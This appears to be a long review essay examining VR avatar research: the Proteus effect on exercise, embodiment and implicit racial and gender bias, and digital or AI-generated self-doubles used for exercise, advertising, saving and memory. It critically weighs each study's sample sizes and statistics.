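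The avatars were built to the same specifications as those in an earlier study that had found lower heart rates, so their design is unlikely to explain the failure. But participants did not rate themselves as fitter, stronger or better at endurance in the athletic body, and they reported little ownership of either body. The self-perception account can therefore explain the failure, because it holds that an avatar changes behavior by first changing how users see themselves. Priming can also explain it, if these bodies didn't bring athletes to mind. The null result therefore leaves open which theory is right.

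Low ownership is the most common explanation for failures like this. Mal, Wolf and colleagues, in *The Impact of Avatar and Environment Congruence on Plausibility, Embodiment, Presence*, dressed the avatars of 59 students in sports or business clothes and placed them in a virtual gym or a virtual office. The students lifted their knees and then their arms for up to two minutes each, and could stop whenever they liked. Those whose avatars' clothes matched the room rated the avatar's fit with its surroundings 6.09 out of 7, compared with 3.79 for the others. But the match did not change their sense of embodiment or the clothes' effect on their exercise.

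Overall, dressing avatars in sports clothes did not make people exercise more. A difference appeared only among students who felt strong ownership of their avatar. Among students whose sense of ownership was one standard deviation above average, those with avatars in sports clothes did about 19 more repetitions of the knee exercise and kept it up for about 35 seconds longer.

Mal and colleagues conclude that strong ownership is key to the Proteus effect. They had predicted this result, which makes it more credible, but they also checked at least five other possible conditions, each against three sets of outcomes. With that many tests, about one significant result is likely by chance. They also measured ownership after the exercise and did not control it, so spending longer moving in front of the mirror may have increased students' feelings of ownership.

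Other evidence on embodiment is divided. Martin Coesel and colleagues list three studies in which a stronger sense of embodiment went with a stronger Proteus effect and three that found no such link. They also describe an experiment that Dupraz and others designed to settle the question, in which the level of embodiment made no difference. But Banakou and others found that an avatar's effects disappeared when its movements did not match the user's. Perhaps users need some minimum connection with the avatar, and embodiment beyond that adds little. That would fit most of these results, but nobody has located the minimum.

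### Customised bodies and ordinary ones

In the 2025 experiment on customised avatars, Kocur and colleagues gave 24 people up to 20 minutes to build a likeness of themselves. They then adapted it into two versions, showing how they might look after a year of healthy living and after a year of unhealthy living. Each person exercised using both of their own versions and the two made by the previous participant.

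The lower heart rate with customised athletic avatars, mentioned earlier, was the only significant result in six tests of whether customisation strengthened the effect of an athletic body. The tests covered heart rate and perceived effort in two tasks each, and two measures of performance. If customisation made no difference and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result.

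The other results point to a simpler explanation than the Proteus effect. People did more biceps curls in their own avatars than in someone else's, whether the avatar looked athletic or not. If they were conforming to the avatar's appearance, they should have done fewer curls as the unfit version of themselves. Kocur and colleagues suggest that people become attached to an avatar they have made and care more about how it performs. Athletic avatars did make both tasks feel easier, but participants had just designed a fit and an unfit version of themselves, so they could probably guess what the researchers expected and may have answered accordingly.

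The theories also conflict over customisation. Giving an avatar the user's own face should weaken the effect if deindividuation drives it, because the face reminds users who they are, but strengthen it if users have to see themselves in the avatar. There is slightly more evidence for the second explanation. Kocur and colleagues cite a treadmill experiment by Navarro and others in which avatars with the runner's own face influenced performance more than avatars with a stranger's. But an exact copy gives users no new trait to live up to, so an avatar that looks like the user except in one respect, such as muscle, may have more influence than either a copy or a stranger.

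An avatar can change behaviour in a direction that is hard to predict. In *Exercising With a Six Pack in Virtual Reality*, Lin, Wu and Yang (2021) recruited 96 people in Taiwan, mostly students, who did not consider themselves muscular. They all followed a workout video of just under four minutes, half with an ordinary avatar and half with one that had a six-pack. Waist sensors recorded about 21% more movement from the people with ordinary avatars.

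Lin and colleagues had predicted this result, although it looks like a failure of the Proteus effect. They reasoned that strong core muscles keep a person steady and reduce unnecessary movement, so people in muscular bodies should move less. They acknowledge that less movement might also reflect differences in how well people did the exercises. They also describe an earlier experiment in which men moved more with avatars of normal weight than with obese ones, and the researchers counted the extra movement as support for the effect. Since a fitter body can predict either more movement or less, a general claim that fit avatars increase activity isn't useful, though a prediction made in advance still has some value.

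The women's confidence is harder to explain as conformity. Women whose avatars had ordinary bodies rated their confidence about doing core exercises at an average of 4.78 out of 7 after exercising, compared with 3.99 for women whose avatars had six-packs. The next day the averages were 4.60 and 3.94. Men showed no such difference, although the test of whether the sexes differed in this respect narrowly missed significance on both days.

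Lin and colleagues also used the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task that measures automatic associations, to see how strongly people linked themselves with muscularity. Among participants whose avatars had six-packs, women made this link more strongly than men. Yet these women were less confident about exercise than women with ordinary avatars. Perhaps the ideal body reminded them how far they were from having one.

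The meaning of an avatar also depends on what its user has heard about it. Hamagashira, Azuma and Shimada (2025), in *Positive Narrativity Enhances Sense of Agency toward a VR Avatar*, gave 32 people the same avatar, an artificial creature called a Golem. Half first heard a story in which it defended a village from bandits, and half heard one in which it attacked the villagers. The first group liked the Golem better and felt more in control of its movements, though the sense of owning its body was the same in both groups. The study did not measure behaviour, so it doesn't show that a story can create a Proteus effect. But people can experience identical bodies differently, so appearance alone is a poor basis for predicting an avatar's effects.

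### A change that users did not report

Many of these studies ask people whether they have changed, but people may not know. Fiedler and colleagues therefore collected movement data as well as questionnaires in the experiment that gave people avatars of themselves and of strangers. Each of the 35 participants spent about 12 minutes in each avatar, exercising in front of a mirror and walking around the room to answer quiz questions.

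Participants used a 1-to-7 scale written for the study to rate how much the avatar had affected their behaviour. The averages were 2.97 for the copy, 2.84 for a stranger of the same gender and 3.11 for a stranger of the opposite gender, with no significant difference. On another questionnaire, about how much their sense of their own body had changed, the scores were 3.57 for the copy and 4.60 for each stranger, but those differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In interviews, 28 people said having an avatar of the opposite gender had not changed their behaviour or their sense of gender.

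The movement data seemed to show something else. The researchers trained a motion-recognition model on the head and hand movements of 14 participants, adjusted it using seven more and tested it on the remaining 14. The model had a profile of how each of those last 14 people moved while using the copy of themselves. It then matched each short recording to the closest profile. If a new body changes how someone moves, the model should pick the wrong person more often.

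The model misidentified people in 12.8% of recordings made with the copy, 27.1% with the stranger of the same gender and 26.7% with the stranger of the opposite gender. Guessing at random among 14 people would be wrong about 93% of the time. So even in a stranger's body, people moved enough like themselves for the model to identify them nearly three times out of four.

The error rate can't show what changed. Someone might have walked more slowly, held their arms differently or looked in the mirror less often, and these changes may have nothing to do with what the avatar's appearance suggests. The software also moved each participant's viewpoint up or down to match the avatar's eyes, rather than adjusting the strangers' bodies to the participant's height. This shift could alter how a person walks and reaches, regardless of what they think of the body.

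A more serious problem is that the 12.8% comes from comparing recordings and profiles from the same session, the one with the copy, while the figures of about 27% come from comparing recordings from one session with profiles from another. People move a little differently each time they put on a headset, because it sits differently, the tracking varies and they get tired or more practised. Varying the order of the avatars keeps any one of them from always coming last, but the first comparison is still within one session and the others are still across two.

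Other results from the same experiment suggest that this could matter a good deal. When the profiles came from the session in the real room, the model was wrong 21.0% of the time for recordings from that session and 52.3% for recordings from VR with the copy. The error rate more than doubled even though both sessions were meant to show the participant's own body. The sessions also differed in headset and room, and their order was fixed, so this doesn't measure the effect of a separate session alone. But it does show that the error rate can rise sharply without a stranger's body. The nearly equal figures for the two strangers are also what one would expect if much of the increase came from changing sessions.

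The study did not include a second session with the same copy. If the model were wrong about 13% of the time in that session, the strangers' bodies would be the likely cause of the increase in errors. If it were wrong about 27% of the time, they would explain none of the increase. The test had only 14 people and no significance test for the error rates, so the result is weak evidence that avatars change people without their knowledge, but a good reason to run the same-copy comparison.

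### Predicting the effect on one person

To predict how an avatar will change a particular user, we need to know what its body means to them, whether they connect it with themselves, and which behaviour that meaning encourages in the task at hand. The avatar's appearance alone doesn't determine any of these. A muscular body may suggest strength to one person and their own shortcomings to another. Kocur and colleagues mention a study in which people resisted acting like an avatar of the celebrity Kim Kardashian, apparently because they associated the avatar with narcissism.

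The published averages are little help, since a correlation of .24 means that the avatar accounts for only about 6% of the variation in behaviour. They also don't show how the effect varies from person to person. In the invented exercise example, people in athletic avatars lasted five minutes longer on average. That could mean that everyone gained five minutes, that half gained ten and the rest nothing, or that most gained ten while a minority lost some. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by giving each person one avatar, because they never observe the same person in both.

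Finding out would require observing the same person several times in each avatar, to separate the avatar's effect from ordinary day-to-day variation. Laboratories rarely have participants for that long. A company whose users return every day could collect this data without knowing which theory is correct.

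## Can a different body change prejudice?

Attitudes to race and gender are a harder test of embodiment than bargaining or exercise, because people form them over years and still have them after taking off the headset. If a few minutes in another body can change these attitudes, an avatar's influence extends well beyond the session.

Most of this research relies on the Implicit Association Test (IAT). In the racial version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones, and in another the pairing is reversed. People who are quicker and more accurate in the first round get a positive score, which researchers interpret as implicit bias against Black people. Implicit bias shows up in automatic responses and may differ from what a person says they believe. Scores run from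 −2 to 2, and by convention 0.15 marks a slight bias, 0.35 a moderate one and 0.65 a strong one. Scores tend to drop when people retake the test, so without a comparison group a drop is weak evidence of reduced bias.

### The experiments that found less bias

The best-known result comes from a 2013 experiment with 60 light-skinned women, all students in Barcelona, which Peck, Seinfeld and colleagues described in *Putting Yourself in the Skin of a Black Avatar*. Each woman took the IAT and came back at least three days later to put on a headset. Fifteen had a light-skinned avatar, 15 a dark-skinned one and 15 a bright purple one, which tested whether any unfamiliar body would have the same effect as a dark-skinned one. Each avatar copied the participant's movements. The remaining 15 women saw no body when they looked down, and in a mirror they saw a dark-skinned figure that moved independently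 of them. After five minutes of looking around, participants watched 12 virtual women walk past, half light-skinned and half dark-skinned, and then took the IAT again with the headset still on.

Scores fell more among women with dark-skinned avatars than among those with light-skinned ones (p = .033). The published statistics convert to an effect size of about d = 0.82, which is large. But with 15 people in each group, only an effect of at least d = 0.75 would have been statistically significant, so the true effect is probably smaller.

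The other two comparisons are weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The group with the dark-skinned avatar did not differ significantly from the group that saw the independent figure in the mirror (p = .24). The difference became significant (p = .023) only when Peck and colleagues adjusted for how nervous participants had felt as the virtual women approached. They had not expected nervousness to matter, and they asked about it after the session, when the avatar might already have affected it. They did not compare the purple group's average with the others because its scores varied so widely. The experiment therefore does not show whether people need to feel that the dark-skinned body is theirs or whether seeing it in the mirror is enough.

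In *Virtual Embodiment of White People in a Black Virtual Body*, Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater (2016) tested whether the effect lasts. Sixty White women copied a virtual Tai Chi teacher for ten minutes, using either a Black or a White avatar, in one, two or three sessions. They took the IAT a week before their first session and a week after their last. The average score was 0.59 beforehand. Afterwards it was 0.36 for women who had used Black avatars and 0.60 for those who had used White ones, excluding one extreme case. The effect size was a partial eta squared of 0.14, equivalent to a d of about 0.8. Both averages still fall in the range that researchers call moderate bias.

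Extra sessions did not significantly strengthen the effect of the Black avatar. When Banakou and colleagues added 30 more women, all with White avatars, scores fell as the number of sessions increased, whichever avatar people used. Practice at the test can't explain this, since everyone took it exactly twice. The teacher's race made no difference either. A company that ran several sessions and saw scores fall could easily attribute the drop to the avatar when something else about the visits caused it.

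Mel Slater's laboratory in Barcelona ran both experiments, so a test by a different team is valuable. Pyasik, Proverbio and Pia (2023), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment*, found that White participants' racial bias scores fell from 0.62 to 0.42 after they used a Black avatar (d = 0.67). Among those who used a White avatar, the drop from 0.45 to 0.38 was not statistically significant.

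This result is weaker confirmation than it appears. As with the drumming rerun, a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups changed by different amounts. The Black-avatar group happened to start with higher scores, and high scores tend to drift back towards the average on a second test. After the session, the two groups had almost the same scores. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a t value of about 1.1 for the difference between the two changes, and it would need to be about 2 for significance.

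Pyasik and colleagues also recorded brain activity while participants read sentences, some of which contradicted a negative racial stereotype. An unexpected ending produces a larger N400, an electrical wave that occurs about 200 to 600 milliseconds later. If having a Black avatar weakened stereotypes, the contradictions should have produced a smaller wave. But they produced the larger wave in both groups, with no significant difference between the avatars. Pyasik and colleagues suggest that embodiment changes how people evaluate a group without changing their stereotypes about it. That is possible, but the comparison included only 32 people and no recordings from before the session, so a change could easily have gone undetected.

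### Settings that remove or reverse the benefit

In the earliest experiment on race and embodiment, Groom, Bailenson and Nass (2009) gave White participants a Black or White avatar and put them through a virtual job interview with a White interviewer. *Investigating Implicit Gender Bias and Embodiment of White Males in Virtual Reality* (Lopez, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants with Black avatars showed more implicit and explicit bias afterwards than those with White avatars.

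Peck and colleagues blame the interview, a situation that people associate with racial discrimination. But they also list other differences from their own experiment, any of which could have mattered. Groom's participants had only 60 to 75 seconds to get used to the avatar, which copied only their head movements, and they were told to imagine a day in the avatar's life.

Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, tested the effect of the setting by changing only that. Ninety-two White women, each given a Black or White avatar, stood at a virtual crossroads for three minutes, waiting for a friend. About 80 virtual passers-by, all White, walked around them. The passers-by smiled and nodded in one version, ignored the women in another, and frowned, stared and turned away in a third.

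With the indifferent crowd, women with Black avatars scored about 0.20 lower on the IAT than those with White avatars, after adjustment for their earlier scores. Banakou and colleagues estimated a probability of about 95%, given their model, that this difference was real. With the friendly crowd, the gap was 0.23. With the hostile crowd, the two groups scored about the same. Participants' stated racial attitudes barely changed in any version.

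The University of Barcelona described the result with the hostile crowd as an increase in bias. Bias was higher than among the other women with Black avatars, but the data don't establish whether a Black avatar in a hostile crowd left people more biased than a White avatar did. The difference between women with Black avatars in the hostile crowd and women with White avatars in the indifferent crowd had a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.26, so the true difference could be as large as the original benefit. Banakou and colleagues had predicted that hostility could cancel or reverse the benefit, which makes the result more credible than if they had explained it only afterwards.

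Playing a violent game may have a similar effect. Grabmeier (2014) reports in *Playing as black* that White people who played as a Black character behaved more aggressively afterwards than those who played as a White character. They also expressed more negative attitudes towards Black people and associated them more strongly with weapons. Like the job interview, the game put the Black avatar in a situation that fits a familiar stereotype.

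Even in a calm setting, having a female avatar didn't reduce men's gender bias. Lopez and colleagues gave 24 White men a male or a female avatar and had them follow a Tai Chi lesson much like the one in Barcelona. Their IAT measured how strongly people associate men with careers and women with family. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.48 among men with female avatars and fell from 0.26 to 0.18 among men with male avatars. The difference between these changes was significant (p = .02) and very large (d = 1.00), but with 12 men in each group, an effect smaller than about d = 0.85 would not have been significant.

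Lopez and colleagues had hoped for less bias and offer two explanations for finding more. The men may have found Tai Chi frustrating and blamed the most noticeable thing about their new body, its sex. Or, because people often stereotype women as bad at sport, the lesson may have brought gender stereotypes to mind. The team didn't measure frustration, so they can't test the first explanation. If the second is right, the same exercise class can be harmless for race and harmful for gender, which would be hard to predict without an experiment. The racial IAT also pairs groups with good and bad words, while the gender IAT pairs them with roles, so the results could differ even if embodiment worked the same way in both.

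Researchers disagree about how to apply these findings. Lopez and colleagues doubt that any activity is gender-neutral, and recommend scenes designed to expose prejudice, such as ones in which men with female avatars are catcalled or ignored in a meeting. They cite an experiment in which people with elderly avatars did a memory exercise that reminded them of their supposed age, and some measures of prejudice against old people still fell. Slater warns that mistreating people in another group's body can be counter-productive if they feel bad during the experience. The hostile crowd experiment supports Slater's warning on race, but its crowd frowned and looked away without any explanation of why this mattered. A scene that helps users recognise discrimination might have a different effect.

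The results may also depend on the equipment. *What my bias meant for my embodiment* (2024) reports a study in which 158 students took a virtual tour on their own computers, with a White avatar, a Black one, an alien one or none. Average IAT scores fell from 0.56 to 0.49, but the avatar made no significant difference. The researchers think that scores fell because of practice with the test, and that the avatars had no effect because the sense of embodiment is weak on a flat screen.

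Another possible reason is that only 54% of the students were White. If the groups had a similar racial mix, about 20 White students used a Black avatar, so the experiment had little chance of detecting the effect that Peck and colleagues reported. The paper also reports that students with a stronger pro-White bias felt more embodied in a Black avatar, but its regression coefficients indicate the opposite, so that finding is hard to interpret.

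### What a lower score means

Even a reliable fall in IAT scores might not mean that anyone is less prejudiced in practice. The test is usually thought to measure associations, so someone who has absorbed years of negative portrayals of Black people will be quicker to pair Black faces with bad words. On this view, having a Black avatar adds a new association between Black people and oneself, and because most people think well of themselves, some of that goodwill transfers to the group.

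Rothermund and Wentura proposed another interpretation, which Banakou and colleagues discuss in their 2016 paper. People may find it easy to group whatever stands out. In a country where pianos are common and sitars are rare, sitars stand out among instruments and unpleasant words stand out among words, so people pair them quickly even if they have nothing against sitars. If that is how the IAT works, ten minutes of looking at a Black body in a mirror might lower a White person's score by making Black faces seem less unusual, without changing that person's feelings about Black people.

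*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, that tried to change scores on the IAT and similar tests, for race and for other subjects such as health. The procedures that worked moved scores by less than about 0.3 standard deviations on average. Larger, more precise studies tended to find smaller effects, so even these averages may be too high. The embodiment experiments reported effects more than twice as large, with d values of 0.7 to 0.8. Either having another body is an unusually powerful intervention, or small samples have exaggerated its effect.

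Most procedures changed behaviour by a trivial amount, if at all. In the 63 samples with enough data, Forscher and colleagues found no significant evidence that changes in implicit scores accounted for any of the change in behaviour. Procedures that made people feel threatened did change behaviour, by about 0.39 standard deviations, but had almost no effect on implicit scores.

This finding means that a lower IAT score is weak evidence of fairer treatment. An AI system that tuned avatars to reduce employees' IAT scores might succeed without changing whom they hire or promote. This is an inference from the meta-analysis, since its experiments did not use AI-designed avatars. Automatic associations may still influence behaviour. Forscher and colleagues acknowledge that poor measurement could have hidden a link. Calvin Lai, one of the two lead authors, told Medical Xpress (2019) that the studies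 mostly tested brief interventions on university students, and that choosing between explanations would take carefully controlled experiments.

The best reply to this objection is a 2017 experiment that measured behaviour directly. People tend to copy the gestures of those they are talking to without noticing, especially with members of their own group. In *Virtual race transformation reverses racial in-group bias*, Hasler, Spanlang and Slater gave 32 White women a Black or a White avatar. Each woman took turns describing photographs with two virtual partners, one Black and one White, who made the same movements, such as touching their face or shifting their weight. Two coders, who could not see anyone's skin colour, counted how often the women made a matching movement within ten seconds.

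The women copied partners more when the partner's skin colour matched their avatar's. With Black avatars, they copied the Black partner about 39% more than the White one (p = .030). With White avatars, they copied the White partner about 48% more than the Black one, though this difference was not quite significant (p = .069). Their own race was the same throughout, so the avatar, or the sight of a matching body, must have caused the difference.

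This is good evidence that embodiment can change social behaviour, but it doesn't support using the IAT to measure that change. IAT scores fell by about the same amount among women with Black avatars (0.11) and those with White avatars (0.09), and they had no significant relation to copying. The women with Black avatars also copied White partners less, so they seem to have switched their favouritism from one group to the other rather than become more even-handed. All of this happened while they were still using the avatar. Hasler and colleagues hope the effect would improve relations between people outside VR, but they did not test that.

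### How long it lasts and which way it goes

The only evidence above that a Black avatar's effect on bias outlasts the session is the difference Banakou and colleagues found after a week. That would be an exceptional result. They cite an earlier study by Lai and others in which no intervention against implicit racial bias had an effect lasting hours or days. However, researchers have seldom looked for lasting effects. In the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines Link Between Unconscious Bias and Its Effect on Behavior*, Forscher says that barely any of the studies in the meta-analysis tried to measure change over time.

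Banakou and colleagues tested people only once after their sessions, so we can't tell whether the effect was fading, steady or growing at the end of that week. A useful next experiment would test people immediately, after a week and after several months, and would also measure how they treat others. It would need far more than 59 women from one campus. If the true effect size (d) is 0.4, half the published figure, a comparison of two groups needs about 200 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting it.

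The direction of the change is harder to predict. White women given Black avatars in a neutral or friendly setting have mostly shown lower IAT scores. But Hasler and colleagues also used a neutral setting, and their participants' scores fell no further with Black avatars than with White ones. In an unplanned analysis, they found that among women with Black avatars, those who liked their Black partner more had larger falls in bias. They point out that the liking could have caused the fall in bias or resulted from it. If liking did reduce bias, the result would depend on how each user gets on with the characters she meets, which a designer can influence but not fully control.

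The theory that goodwill towards oneself transfers to the avatar's group predicts that embodiment should reduce bias most in people with high self-esteem. Banakou and colleagues measured self-esteem in 2020 to test this, but nearly all their participants were in the normal range or above it, so they could not learn much. People with low self-esteem would be the most informative group, because the theory implies that they have little goodwill to transfer.

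There is even less evidence for other groups. The experiments that found lower racial bias mostly recruited young White women at European universities, and the only result here for men with female avatars was an increase in prejudice. An operator who gave a different group of users a different kind of body would be guessing whether it would reduce their prejudice, increase it or have no effect.

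## What happens when people see a copy of themselves doing something they never did?

In the experiments described so far, the virtual body generally moved when its user moved. A digital double looks like a real person, but its designer decides what it does. It can run on a treadmill while that person stands still, or wear a brand that person has never heard of. People usually see it from outside, as another figure in the room or on a screen.

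Explanations of the Proteus effect concern what an avatar's appearance suggests about its user, but a double may also influence people by example. Researchers who study doubles often draw on the psychologist Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, which holds that people learn by watching others act and seeing what happens to them, and that they learn more from people who resemble them. Someone learning a tennis serve could watch a professional, who serves perfectly but isn't much like them, or a video of themselves serving badly. A double can show the learner someone who looks like them serving as well as the professional.

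### Doubles that exercise

In *Virtual Self-Modeling*, Fox and Bailenson (2009) report three experiments on whether seeing a virtual double of themselves could get people to exercise. They made each double by modelling the participant's face from photographs and putting it on a generic body.

In the first experiment, 63 students did three sets of 12 arm exercises in VR, stood still for two minutes, and could then either stop or carry on exercising. Some faced a double that became 1% narrower with every repetition and 1% wider for every three seconds of inactivity. Others faced a double that never changed, or an empty room. Students with the changing double did an average of 16.0 voluntary repetitions, compared with 1.7 for those with the unchanging double and 0.6 for those in the empty room. The difference between the two groups with doubles was very large, at about d = 1.0. But the standard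 deviation in the changing-double group was 19.4, more than the average, so a few keen exercisers probably account for much of the difference.

A figure that shrinks as you exercise is also more fun than one that doesn't change, no matter whose face it has. The second experiment controlled for this by giving everyone a changing figure. Fifty-three people marched on the spot in front of a figure with either their own face or a stranger's. Those who saw their own face averaged 62.2 voluntary repetitions, compared with 28.2 for those who saw a stranger's (d of about 0.7). It made no significant difference whether the figure lost weight when they exercised or gained weight when they stopped.

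The likeness was poor. On a five-point scale for resemblance to themselves, people rated their own double 2.7 on average and the stranger 2.0. If the result is right, a rough resemblance is enough to change behaviour.

In the third experiment, 73 people did no exercise during the session. For just over five minutes they watched their double running, their double standing around, or a stranger running. They also memorised numbers that flashed on the figure's chest, and none of them guessed the purpose of the study. A day later, those who had seen their double run reported an average of 142 minutes of exercise since the session, compared with 67 minutes for those who had watched a stranger run and 62 for those who had watched their double stand around.

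The extra hour of exercise is the weakest of the three results, though it would be a remarkable effect for five minutes of watching. Participants reported their own minutes, and 142 minutes is a lot for one day, even among active students. The two questionnaire items that made up the exercise measure had a correlation of only .18. The groups did not differ in walking, climbing stairs or cycling. Fox and Bailenson call the findings preliminary.

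Another Stanford project, *The use of virtual self models to promote self-efficacy and physical activity*, found that people copied their own double more than they copied a stranger, both during the session and 24 hours later. This adds some support, but it comes from the same university and may include some of the same experiments. Fox, Bailenson and Ricciardi looked for a physical explanation by measuring sweat on ten people's skin. Arousal was highest when people saw their own double running or a stranger standing around. The response to the running double might explain why it gets people moving. The response to the stranger is puzzling, and with ten people it could easily be chance.

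People don't always copy what their double does. Fox, Bailenson and Binney (2009) showed people a virtual model eating and measured whether they then ate sweets. Men who felt strongly present in the virtual room were more likely than other men to eat them, while women who felt strongly present were less likely than other women to do so. Fox and colleagues connect this to known differences in how men and women eat. The experiment didn't control how present people felt, so some other difference between them might explain the results. Even so, an operator couldn't assume that showing a behaviour would encourage it.

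### Doubles that sell, save and remember

Seeing a double may also affect what people want to buy. Ahn and Bailenson (2011) reported three experiments on "self-endorsing", in which an advertisement shows the viewer using the product. According to Grady AdPR's *New AdPR professor Sun Joo Ahn publishes virtual reality study* (2011), the brand was unfamiliar to participants. In online advertisements, people liked the brand more and were more willing to buy it when they saw themselves endorsing it than when they saw a stranger do so, and photographs worked better than text. In VR, people preferred the clothing brand that their virtual self wore to the brand that others wore. Based on the third experiment, Ahn and Bailenson attributed part of the effect to the virtual self being interactive, which suggests that controlling a double adds to the effect of its likeness.

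Ahn and Bailenson attribute the results to self-referencing, in which people process new information by connecting it with what they know about themselves. A later paper, *Self-endorsing in Digital Advertisement*, supports this in a study of 63 people, again for unfamiliar brands. Advertisements with both the viewer's name and picture improved attitudes more than those with the picture alone or with neither. This complicates the earlier finding about photographs, since here the photograph needed to be paired with a name.

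These studies measured attitudes and intentions, and people often don't buy what they say they would. People have no settled opinion of an unfamiliar brand, so a double probably has more influence there than over a choice between two brands they have used for years. In a 2014 review, Ahn and Bailenson acknowledged that formal research on self-endorsing was limited, although companies had already begun to invest in it.

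The best-known attempt to use an altered likeness for someone's own good aimed to increase retirement saving. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self*, Hershfield, Goldstein and colleagues (2011) showed people either their present face or an aged version of it in a virtual mirror, then asked them to divide an imaginary $1,000 between several uses. People who had seen their aged face put about $172 into a retirement account, compared with about $80 for the others. The mirror reflection was strictly speaking an avatar, but other experiments in the paper used aged pictures on a screen. Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues (2023) later tested the idea on real pension savers in Mexico and found that people shown their aged faces were more likely to contribute.

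Doubles might also change what people remember. Segovia and Bailenson (2009) showed some children a virtual copy of themselves doing something they had never done, such as swimming with whales. Primary school children who saw the copy formed more false memories of the event than those who just waited. But so did those who only imagined the event, so the double may have worked mainly by helping children picture it. Preschool children formed false memories at about the same rate whatever they saw.

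AI makes it much easier to produce images and videos of people doing things they never did. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs and later showed some of them versions that AI had edited or turned into video. People who saw AI-generated videos of edited photographs had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the originals again. The photographs were not of the participants, so the study did not test whether an edited video of yourself at a party could make you misremember the party, though that is a reasonable inference.

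### Doubles made with AI

More recent studies have used AI to make the double. *Shape of You* (Funke, Matapurkar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people exercised better when a virtual trainer had their own face.

*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an effect lasts, using 28 participants in three groups. The researchers filmed six people with different builds exercising with good form. In the first group, each participant chose the build they would like to have, and face-swapping software put their face on the footage of the person with that build. They then watched a clip of 30 to 40 seconds before each exercise, every day for a week. The second group heard encouraging messages in an AI clone of their own voice, and a control group received only spoken instructions.

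By the end of the week, the video group's crunch scores had risen from their first-day level by about 62 percentage points more than the control group's. For wall-sits, in which people hold a sitting position against a wall, the estimated advantage was 31 points, but the standard error was 43, so the true difference could easily be zero. The cloned voice brought no reliable benefit, and many participants found it funny or distracting.

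The crunch result doesn't show that the participant's own face mattered. The control group watched no daily video, so a video of a fit stranger might have worked as well. The groups were also very small, and measuring everyone against a single first day makes a person who did badly that day appear to have improved a lot.

He and colleagues then ran a four-week study of the videos with 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first study. People who watched their doubles did better than the control group throughout, but they improved more slowly after about two weeks. In interviews, they said they had got used to the videos but kept the goal the videos had given them. Only 15 people stayed until the end. The two groups dropped out at similar rates, which makes the comparison fairer, but the people who stayed were probably the most motivated. Still, the study lasted much longer than most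 studies of controlled avatars.

Doubles can now hold conversations too. In *Future You* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues had people chat by text with an AI version of themselves at 60. The software aged their photograph and used their questionnaire answers to invent the older self's memories. In a study of 344 people, those who chatted with their future selves reported feeling less anxious and more connected to the person they would become. These are immediate self-reports, so they don't show whether anyone later made different choices.

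*CyberSelf* (2026) describes a more elaborate system that puts a photorealistic double of the user in a VR room. The double speaks in a clone of the user's voice, and a large language model (an AI system that generates text) writes its words. The double describes the user's own problem and distress, and the user tries to help it. The reasoning is that people often judge other people's problems more wisely than their own, so it may help them to see their problem as someone else's.

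In the first study, 24 people had this conversation three times: once in text alone, once with the cloned voice added, and once with the voice and the visible double. After each version, people felt better, more hopeful and less anxious. The full version produced the largest gains on most measures and the longest conversations. In the second study, 12 people, 11 of them men, used the full version once a week for four weeks. They generally felt better after each session, and their scores at the end of sessions tended to rise from week to week.

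There are good reasons to doubt that the double caused these improvements. In the 24-person study, participants had to immerse themselves in the negative emotions their problem caused before answering the first questionnaire of a session. They could end the conversation once their distress had eased, and they answered the second questionnaire straight afterwards. Almost anyone would score better under those conditions. Neither study had a group who spent the time doing something else, and the text version helped too. According to the abstract, the full version also produced the strongest physiological signs of emotional regulation, but the results consist only of questionnaires and records of the conversations.

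### Disliking the copy

Better technology has not made people fond of digital copies of themselves. Liu, Haque and Yumak (2025) made two copies of each of 22 people for *I don't like my avatar*, one realistic and one cartoonish, and animated both with recordings of that person's face and voice. Participants came in pairs who knew each other, and each person watched videos of their own copies, their partner's and a stranger's.

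People rated copies of themselves as less realistic overall than copies of their partner or a stranger, and as eerier than copies of a stranger. They also found realistic copies eerier and less appealing than cartoons. The title slightly overstates the findings, because people did not rate their own copies as significantly less appealing than copies of others.

The simplest explanation for the dislike is that people can only spot mistakes in a face they know. A stranger can't tell that the copy has the wrong nose. Some of the realistic copies also had jittery movements, which people would notice most in themselves. If this explanation is right, the dislike should fade as the copies improve, whereas a general discomfort with seeing oneself would remain.

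Bailenson, Blascovich and Guadagno (2008) found that people in VR behaved more intimately towards virtual representations of themselves than towards those of other people. People can find a copy creepy and still treat it as connected to them. The effect in the exercise experiments doesn't require people to like the double, only to see what happens to it as relevant to themselves.

### When the avatar moves by itself

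An avatar can also become a double during a session. In VR training, patients or athletes may control an avatar for a while before the system takes over its body to demonstrate the correct movement. *Out of Control* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an avatar that looks and sounds like its user can keep the user feeling embodied when this happens.

Each of the 24 participants did four versions of a short task, building a castle from nine blocks. In every version, they saw through an avatar's eyes and could see the avatar in a mirror. They controlled the avatar in two versions, and in the other two it built the castle without them. The avatar had either the participant's own face and a clone of their voice, or a stranger's face and voice.

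Losing control had clear costs. On seven-point scales, the average rating for agency fell from 4.40 to 3.34 and frustration rose from 2.52 to 3.38. Likeness did not significantly affect either. But it did strengthen people's feeling of being located in the avatar's body, and it greatly increased self-attribution, the sense that the avatar was them or shared their attributes:

| Average self-attribution (1 to 7) | User controls the avatar | Avatar moves by itself |
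|---|---|---|
| User's own face and voice | 4.58 | 3.94 |
| Stranger's face and voice | 3.08 | 2.25 |

Guo and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that likeness can "buffer" the loss of embodiment. Taking away control lowered self-attribution by 0.64 points with the user's own likeness and by 0.83 with a stranger's, and those drops did not differ significantly. Likeness raised the score by a similar amount whether or not people had control, so it compensated for the loss without preventing it.

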